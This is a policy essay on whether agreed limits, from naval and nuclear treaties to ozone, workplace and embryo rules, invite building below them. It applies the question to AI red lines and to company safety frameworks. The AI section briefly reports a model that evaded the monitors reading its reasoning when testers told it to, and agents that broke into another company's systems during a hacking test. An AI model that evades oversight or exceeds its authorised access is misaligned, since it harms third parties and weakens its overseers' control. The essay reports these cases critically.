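The United States would almost certainly have added the warheads without the agreement, because it had begun doing so two years earlier. It had also stopped adding launchers in 1967, so the freeze barely constrained it. The Soviet Union was still building missile silos and would probably have had more launchers without SALT I. The limit on missile defences might have slowed the growth in warheads, since American officials had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. But the programme continued after that reason had largely disappeared.

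### The 150-kiloton test limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect in March 1976, and the United States exploded several larger devices in the weeks before. The agreement did not limit the number of tests, and each country went on to conduct more than 200.

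Weapons larger than the test limit also entered service, because designers could test a weapon at reduced power and calculate how the full version would behave. In 1983 the United States introduced a 1.2-megaton bomb, eight times the limit, and later in the decade a submarine warhead of about 475 kilotons.

Most American tests had been below 150 kilotons before the agreement, and more accurate missiles were reducing the need for very powerful warheads. Without the limit, the two countries would probably have carried out a similar number of tests, a few of them much larger. The limit also led to a long dispute in which American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, partly because they assumed that shock waves travel through the rock at Soviet test sites as they do in Nevada. Waves travel more efficiently beneath the main Soviet site, so the explosions looked bigger than they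 were. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

### New START and the months since it expired

New START, signed in 2010, gave the United States and Russia until February 2018 to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not limit short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

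The limit required little of Russia, which had 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty took effect in 2011. Russia increased its total to nearly 1,800 in 2016, before the limit applied, and then reduced it by the deadline. In the last figures both countries exchanged, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum, and the United States declared 1,420. Both countries were replacing their missiles, submarines and bombers, which the treaty allowed. Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which fitted the treaty's categories. Vladimir Putin presented them as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had expanded after withdrawing in 2002 from the 1972 treaty that limited them.

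Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months.

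According to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva said in July that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. But he complained that it had confirmed it was ready to load warheads from storage and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

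The expiry could eventually help to show whether the limit was holding the two countries back. If it was, their deployed warheads should now rise. But without inspections outsiders can only estimate the numbers, and a rise might also be a response to China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States.

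### How much of the growth the limits caused

| Limit | What grew outside it | Already under way? | Likely course without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Heavy cruisers, with 23 built, begun or authorised in the US by 1929 | Partly; navies were planning larger cruisers | More battleships, and cruisers of more varied size |
| SALT I, 1972 | Separately aimed US missile warheads, from 1,710 before 1970 to about 7,300 | Yes, since 1970 | Similar US growth; more Soviet launchers |
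| Test limit, 1974 | Tests below 150 kilotons, more than 200 by each country | Yes | Similar number of tests, some larger |
| New START, 2010 | New delivery systems outside its categories | Partly | Probably more US warheads; little change for Russia |

The cruisers are the only case here with good evidence that a limit changed what states built below it. In the other cases, governments mostly continued programmes they already had. Each judgement about what a state would have done without a treaty is a guess based on its earlier plans and budgets, because there is no identical state without the treaty to compare it with.

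Governments also choose what to limit, which makes treaties look worse than they are. They are most willing to give up weapons they no longer want, so they will tend to build up other weapons whether or not they sign anything. Hall describes the naval agreements of the later 1930s as an extreme case, written in terms that "permitted their signatories to do what they wished". An AI treaty could go the same way if each government accepted only the red lines that its own companies and armed forces had no plans to cross. Such a treaty would do little good, but it would not have caused whatever they did instead.

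### New weapons as the price of a treaty

A treaty can lead to new weapons more directly when a government needs the support of people who dislike the treaty. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, and doubtful senators listen to the armed forces. Military leaders can therefore ask for programmes the treaty doesn't cover in return for supporting it.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly made their support conditional on safeguards that included a vigorous programme of underground testing. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the ban. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress he could not support SALT I unless Congress also funded new weapons such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Jimmy Carter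 approved the ten-warhead MX missile less than two weeks before signing the next agreement, SALT II, in 1979. While seeking votes for New START, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

Japan's government made a similar deal over the London treaty, offering the navy more money in return for accepting the limits, as Hall describes. The quarrel still helped nationalists take the navy out of civilian control. In 1921, before talks began, the British Admiralty argued that it had to start new battleships so that Britain would have something to give up in negotiations, and the government set aside £2.5 million to replace old ships. The prospect of talks could also reduce building, as when Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929 in the hope that others would follow.

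It is hard to say how many of these weapons would have been built without the treaty. The services had already wanted most of them, and the treaty gave them an opportunity to insist. But Congress had been sceptical of expensive nuclear programmes around 1970, so Laird's condition may well have made a difference. In AI policy, companies could similarly demand a subsidy for military AI or a promise to block stricter state laws in return for accepting a short list of bans.

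There is also some evidence that the 1963 ban made people complacent. The historian Paul Boyer argued in 1984 that American activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after it, partly because the treaty made the danger seem smaller. Radioactive fallout, the danger parents worried about most, had in fact diminished greatly. Boyer gave several other reasons for the collapse, including the Vietnam War, which drew activists away.

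### The defence of partial limits

Defenders of these treaties argue that even a high limit lets each side know what to expect. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its navy to 35% of the size of Britain's. Hitler did not intend to be bound for long, and the agreement did not really limit German building. But Hall thinks it may have helped Britain anyway, because the Admiralty knew what size of fleet to expect and did not fear it. Otherwise the government might have spent money on battleships instead of the air force, which needed it. Naval Gazing adds that the size limits restrained even countries that cheated. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was less dangerous than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns.

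Inspection is a stronger defence for the nuclear agreements. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count launchers. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the United States and Russia carried out 328 before inspections stopped in 2020. American inspectors could look under the nose cone of a Russian missile and count the warheads, which no satellite can do. AI has nothing comparable, so a treaty with a few narrow red lines could still be worth having if it gave inspectors access to laboratories.

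Later agreements used these methods to make cuts. START I, signed in 1991, limited each country to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, addressing the gap SALT I had left. By then, 19 years had passed since SALT I, and most of the extra warheads had been in service for over a decade. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War was probably the main reason, and both countries also retired many weapons that no treaty covered. But each would have found it harder to make deep cuts in its long-range forces without being able to check on the other.

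### The nuclear taboo and conventional bombing

No nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty generally forbids them to. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) attributes this partly to a shared belief that using the weapons would be wrong. Such a taboo is more like an AI red line than a tonnage limit is, because it rules out an action entirely.

Tannenwald also identifies what she calls the permissive effects of a taboo. The taboo divides weapons into unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction" and ordinary "conventional" ones. People then watch the first category so closely that they judge the second less severely, even when a conventional weapon does as much harm.

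Her example is the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders barely considered nuclear weapons, and in December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided against using them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. But the coalition destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died from disease and a lack of food, water and medical care. It also used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials had compared to a small nuclear explosion. Officials explained that they could do as much damage without the moral burden of using nuclear weapons. A few commentators pointed out that a small nuclear weapon used against troops in the desert might have killed fewer people.

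These statements show that officials treated the kind of weapon as more important than the damage, but not that the bombing would have been lighter without the taboo. American aircraft killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, before there were nuclear weapons to compare with firebombs. Without the taboo, commanders in 1991 might have used nuclear weapons as well. Attention to one category of weapon also has not prevented campaigns against others. Many states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Tannenwald writes only that the taboo "may" have permissive effects, and she doesn't argue for weakening it.

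A red line on AI carries an equivalent risk because it sorts systems into categories. If officials came to regard machine-ordered nuclear strikes as unthinkable, they might call every other military system "human-controlled" and examine it less closely, however little the human did.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. By the following April more than 70,000 people had died, mostly from conventional weapons. Brookings' *The Blurry Red Line* argued that by drawing the line at chemical weapons, the administration was also saying that those deaths had not crossed one. Washington Monthly (2013) reported that some writers, including the political scientist John Mueller, wanted to erase the line because they doubted that chemical weapons were worse than others.

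On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin, killing 1,429 people by the American count. Obama threatened air strikes but called them off after Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, agreed to give up his chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October and declared a stockpile of 1,300 tonnes, which international teams removed and destroyed. The war continued with conventional weapons, and the UN later estimated that it had killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

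Defenders of the line reply that a rule that works should not be abandoned because other weapons kill more people. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, makes this argument against Mueller. The Forward maintained that fear of American reprisal had led Assad to use chemical weapons less than he otherwise would have. But his forces did use them again, and investigators held the forces responsible for several chlorine attacks from 2014 onwards and for a sarin attack in 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Chlorine was easier to keep because it has industrial uses and was not part of the declared stockpile, although the convention bans its use as a weapon.

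The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s offers a rough comparison. The Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's use of chemical weapons, and Iraq went on using them for years (American Legion, 2013). Playing down the gas attacks did not make Washington less tolerant of conventional killing in the same war.

The timing also weakens the claim that Obama's words signalled tolerance. Assad's forces had been shelling and shooting civilians for well over a year before August 2012 without any American intervention, so he had little to learn from the statement. The 2013 agreement may have mattered more, because destroying the chemical stockpile required Assad's cooperation, which gave Western governments a reason not to hurry his removal. Historians would need records of how he and his generals interpreted the red line to show that the line itself encouraged conventional attacks. Some of those records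 may become available now that his government has fallen, in December 2024.

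## Whether agreed limits tighten, hold or loosen over time

A short list of AI red lines would be less worrying if governments were likely to lengthen it. The United States and the Soviet Union took 19 years to close the gap that SALT I left for extra warheads, but the parties to some other agreements have moved much faster. A narrow red line could be a reasonable way to start a ratchet, in which parties tighten a limit in steps and seldom loosen it. But the line would cover less and less of the danger if it stayed fixed while AI improved, and it would hardly constrain companies if governments loosened it whenever one came close.

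### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and circuit-board cleaning. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. The United States had wanted much stricter limits and the European Community much looser ones. Scientists had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop the gases from building up in the atmosphere.

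In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move this quickly because the treaty has an adjustment procedure. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Any party can then propose a stricter schedule, which the others must receive six months before they vote. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough. Under the present rule, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrial ones. Six months after formal notice, the new schedule binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

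This shortcut covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new one, the parties have to amend the text, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

New evidence arrived soon after the signing. In early March 1988 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told three American senators that the science did not justify a phase-out. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The company could expect to sell the substitutes. Some users found they needed no new chemical. Electronics makers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or changed how they soldered so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

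The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by the industrial countries paid their additional costs of switching away from CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave manufacturers less reason to move there.

Some substitutes for CFCs were also harmful. HCFCs damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do, and HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. At first, a company that switched to either complied fully. The parties set limits on HCFCs in 1992, brought the final dates forward by a decade in 2007, and agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs. The original ban pushed industry towards chemicals just outside its scope, and repeated review let the parties respond, although for HFCs this took almost 30 years.

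The 1987 Montreal Protocol allowed countries to keep using half as much CFC as before. Manufacturers took this as a sign that CFCs had no future and began looking for replacements, rather than settling for the permitted amount as they should have if a limit made everything below it look acceptable. AI developers might also look for alternatives after a first red line if they expected others to follow. But nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake, whereas developers and governments often want the abilities that a red line would forbid.

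### Workplace limits that date from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical American workers may breathe in. Congress let the new agency adopt existing standards in its first two years without the usual hearings, and in 1971 OSHA adopted more than 400 limits. Most came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association still revises its list every year, but most of OSHA's limits have not changed since 1971.

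In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that lowered 212 limits and set limits for 164 substances that had none. It estimated that the changes would prevent nearly 700 deaths a year. Industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought too lax. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule.

The appeals court did not object to one rule covering hundreds of substances, but it held that OSHA had to show, separately for each one, that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit. The Supreme Court had set the first requirement for stricter limits in a 1980 case about benzene. OSHA had relied on brief summaries of the health studies and on cost estimates for broad groups of industries. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and OSHA went back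 to enforcing the old limits.

Since then the agency has had to revise its limits roughly one substance at a time. Congress's audit office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a new standard. The 1989 rule had lowered the limit for n-hexane, a solvent that can damage the nerves, from 500 parts per million to 50, the level the hygienists' association recommended. After the court's decision the legal limit returned to 500. A workshop can therefore have 400 parts per million in its air, eight times the recommended level, and still comply with the federal limit.

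OSHA warns employers that many of its limits are outdated and do not adequately protect health, and since 2013 it has published newer recommendations alongside them. Some states enforce stricter limits, and many large companies voluntarily follow the association's list. A small workshop without a hygienist is more likely to know only the legal limit.

People fear something similar from AI red lines. Nobody in government concluded that 400 parts per million of n-hexane was safe. The limit stayed the same as knowledge improved, and the regulator had to prove its case again for each change. A list of AI red lines could go out of date in the same way, and much faster, if negotiators had to reopen the whole treaty to add each new danger.

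### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that researchers should not grow human embryos for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a groove called the primitive streak appears, marking the start of the body plan, and an embryo can usually no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Several other countries also put it into law, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research included it in its guidelines.

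For three decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments to comply with the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research. It still asked for public discussion in each country, compliance with local law and a special review before anyone went ahead.

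Scientists had a serious argument for the change, since many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks and researchers know little about why. Opponents replied that the public had accepted embryo research partly because of a firm limit, which would mean little if scientists relaxed it as soon as it got in their way. Both points can be right. The reason for choosing the primitive streak as the limit had not changed by 2021, but stopping there meant giving up more research than before.

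The society's guidelines cannot override national law. Britain's fertility regulator proposed a new limit of 28 days in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the Act, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. Scientists can now also build embryo-like structures from stem cells. In 2025 the society prohibited researchers from placing these in a uterus or growing them to the point where they could survive as a baby.

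The history complicates the case for drawing AI red lines early. It is easy to agree on a limit on something nobody can do yet, but perfect compliance in the early years is little evidence that the limit will last. The limit is harder to keep once a laboratory can cross it and has a good reason to want to.

### From 2°C to 1.5°C

In 1996, European Union governments adopted a limit of 2°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, and countries generally agreed on it at the 2010 UN climate talks in Cancún. Small island states objected that 2°C would put much of their land under water, but some people still treated any warming below that level as safe. Estimates of how many tons of carbon dioxide countries can still emit within that limit encourage this view.

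The Cancún agreement also scheduled a review of the target. From 2013 to 2015 government negotiators questioned dozens of scientists, and the resulting report rejected the view that warming of up to 2°C is safe. It recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit to defend, since less warming is always preferable. In December 2015 the Paris Agreement committed countries to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice concluded in its 2025 climate opinion that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal.

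The parties to the climate talks noticed that their limit on warming was being treated as permission to warm up to it, so they tightened it, but their emissions did not fall enough to match. The year 2024 was about 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century. Forecasts from around 2015 were above 3°C, though much of the improvement since then is due to cheaper solar power and batteries. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own contribution and must submit a new one every five years. Each contribution is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, but nobody can punish a government that falls short.

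### Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies have revised their own limits several times. Most of these limits are capability thresholds rather than red lines, but the revisions show how quickly a promise can change when its maker can rewrite it. In the original version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated that commitment. By July 2026 the company had issued eight revisions. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's public announcements describe the main changes and the reasons it gave for them.

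| Version | Added or tightened | Relaxed or dropped | Reason for relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Needless complexity |
| May 2025 | None | Protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could do it, so little effect on risk |
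| February 2026 | Public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports | Promise to hold back unsafe models regardless of rivals | One company stopping alone might make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Duty to disclose when a public report has redactions | Unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive |

The first of these revisions also changed the response to a model that could replicate and adapt on its own, the ability that campaigners most often want to ban. Originally, such a model would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. From October 2024 it would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require the stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed in its log that it had finished one round of tests three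 days late, shortly before it lengthened the interval between tests.

These adjustments were small compared with the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because tests could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could achieve some future safeguards alone. It could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead it split the policy into measures it planned to take by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

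The old promise was meant to force companies to treat safeguards as urgent, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by one of the people who developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic credits its policy with making it build better filters against requests about biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research group GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

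Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research is met when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further. On 8 July 2026, the company clarified that progress at a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

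On 10 November Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The July wording therefore did not let the company avoid the threshold for long. But meeting the threshold no longer obliges the company to stop. Instead, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company and public reports on the results.

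Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause counts against the idea that a company with a looser promise will always behave worse. But since no fixed rule required it, Anthropic can end it whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

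### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored how dangerous models were with their safeguards in place. The company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The 2025 revision kept the "High" and "Critical" levels but tied them to the safeguards a model must have. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the two versions, called the new one clearer and better on the dangers of using models inside the company, but criticized it for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

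The revision dropped persuasion from the main list of risks because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was unconvinced, since the earlier version's worst case had been a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted. OpenAI wrote this escape clause ten months before Anthropic made its own promise depend on competitors, so Anthropic's change cannot have caused it.

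OpenAI first faced its highest threshold on 7 August 2026, when it determined that its model Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards, and in one set of tests Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to.

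The Critical level worked as a capability threshold is meant to, but after 27 days it was clear that it was not a red line.

An accident led OpenAI to tighten its practice more than any scheduled revision had. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and began to monitor all tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that the monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and promised to extend the framework. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any of their most advanced training runs of this kind.

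Google DeepMind has expanded its framework since the first version in May 2024, which defined dangerous levels of ability in areas such as biology and hacking. In February 2025 it added recommended levels of security and a section on models that might deceive their overseers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped a similar risk five months earlier on much the same evidence. DeepMind also warned in 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

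Across the three companies, duties to test, monitor and report have mostly increased, while promises to stop have come to depend more on what competitors do. Researchers would have to look at both the thresholds and the new reports to see both changes.

### Why some limits tighten

| Limit | Scheduled review | Who can change it | Who bears the cost of a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | At least every four years | Parties, by two-thirds vote if necessary | Producers, who could sell substitutes; a fund for poorer countries |
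| US workplace chemicals | None for most limits | OSHA, with proof for each substance | Employers |
| Embryo research | None in British law | Parliament; scientists for their own guidelines | Researchers, and perhaps future patients |
| Global warming | Every five years | Parties, by consensus | Every country, very unevenly |
| AI companies' policies | Company's choice | The company | The company, if rivals do not follow |

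Scheduled review helped with CFCs and the 2°C target because governments had to look at new evidence. But review alone was not enough to bring down emissions. Similarly, the EU must review its list of banned AI practices every year, but adding to it still takes new legislation.

Limits that are easy to amend can be either tightened or loosened. OSHA's limits are so hard to change that they protect workers poorly, while Anthropic can change its policy within weeks and has used this freedom both to add duties and to drop a central promise. The ozone treaty is also easy to change, but no producer can change it alone. An AI treaty could copy this by letting a large majority add a red line and requiring near-unanimity to remove one.

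Independent science matters most when the people who would pay for a stricter limit also control the evidence. The ozone panels included industry engineers, who knew which substitutes worked, but the panels reported to all parties to the Montreal Protocol. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, could play a similar role if companies gave it the access they now give a few chosen evaluators.

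Whether a limit holds probably depends more on what people give up by obeying it than on any of the procedures. DuPont changed its mind when the evidence became hard to dispute and it had something else to sell. The embryo limit held while researchers gave up nothing by obeying it, and came under pressure once they did. Some AI red lines prohibit things that have a substitute, since a government can keep people in charge of nuclear launches and give up little. A ban on AI that conducts its own research would demand much more, because a company that obeyed it alone could lose its market to one that did not. Companies cited this kind of competition when they loosened their promises. The ozone treaty dealt with that problem by binding competitors to the same rules and restricting trade with outsiders. A voluntary list does neither, so it is least likely to work for the red lines that most need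 a way to tighten over time without loosening again.

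## Rules that keep duties in force below a limit

The parties to the ozone treaty kept their limits useful by tightening them. Lawmakers can also leave a limit unchanged and add a duty that still applies to everyone below it. British safety law, American workplace law and ordinary accident law all do this in some form, and the Red Cross wants states to do the same for autonomous weapons.

### Britain's three bands of risk

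The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* traces the British scheme to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1987 the head of the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE wrote them for nuclear power first. In 2001 it published a version for all industries, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three bands.

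| Band | A person's yearly risk of death | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Take any reasonably practicable steps, though inspectors rarely ask for more |

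The figures are guidelines, but the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes reducing risk a legal duty. It requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The employer has to prove this, so if the evidence is unclear, the precaution is required.

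The scheme also includes a few absolute bans. Britain has prohibited the making and use of 2-naphthylamine, which causes cancer, since 1967, because employers could not reliably control workers' exposure to it. Manufacturers still had a duty to reduce the risks of other chemicals.

British employers do not seem to have treated the upper limit as a target. In 1999–2000, when the limit was 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE observed that the limits "rarely bite". These low rates are weaker evidence that the duty worked than they seem, because the limits were designed for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries would have been below them even without the duty. An industry's average can also be low even if a few of its jobs are very dangerous.

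The rules on chemicals show the difference the duty makes. In 2001 British employers had to keep exposure to the most harmful substances below a maximum and then reduce it further, as far as was reasonably practicable. Since 2005 this further duty has covered substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or asthma. A British workshop at four-fifths of such a maximum could be breaking the law, whereas the American workshop with 400 parts per million of n-hexane in its air complies at four-fifths of its limit.

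### What a company has to spend

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. Each worker's yearly risk of dying in the explosion is therefore at most 1 in 100,000. That is in the tolerable band, so the company has to consider spending more on safety. The example comes from the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance from the files of UKOPA, a pipeline operators' association.

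| Harm prevented | Number | Value of preventing each | Value × yearly chance × 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the company refuse any measure costing more than £8,200. The British test multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which is larger for more serious risks. HSE thought a factor above 10 was unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. It would probably have to install a £60,000 safety system, even though that is seven times the calculated benefit. The amounts are higher today. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, so the deaths alone would justify spending about £113,000.

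The company does the calculation, and it has an obvious reason to choose low figures for the risk and high ones for the cost. The draft guidance limits this. A company cannot use the calculation to defend an intolerable risk or escape a specific legal duty. It cannot reject recognised good practice unless its alternative works at least as well. It must also allow for errors in its estimates. If the true benefit could be three times the estimate, a price of £200,000 would not clearly excuse the company, because the true upper limit might be £246,000.

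A factor of three would be a small error in an estimate of AI risk, because nobody has a reliable accident rate for most of the harms that AI red lines address. If the chance of the explosion were a thousand times higher than the engineers thought, the £82,000 would become £82 million. A duty to reduce AI risk could still work without the calculation, but it would have to rely on good practice and on making developers justify a decision to stop reducing risk further.

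### Where the British duty falls short

Inspectors seldom need a calculation. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, they usually compare an employer's precautions with accepted good practice. If a few employers do better than that, inspectors should not demand the same of others until HSE has recognised the higher standard as good practice. Employers that have been doing better may also relax to the accepted standard. Most employers may therefore stop at good practice. This is the same problem as a limit that becomes a target, but at a much safer level than 1 in 1,000, and HSE can raise the level without new legislation.

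The European Commission thought the cost test was too lenient on employers and took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2007 that the Commission had not proved its case. HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* states that Great Britain has some of the lowest rates of work injury and death in Europe. Many things besides the duty could explain those rates, such as the small number of people still working in heavy industry. Enforcement has become harder because HSE's government funding fell by about half in real terms during the 2010s.

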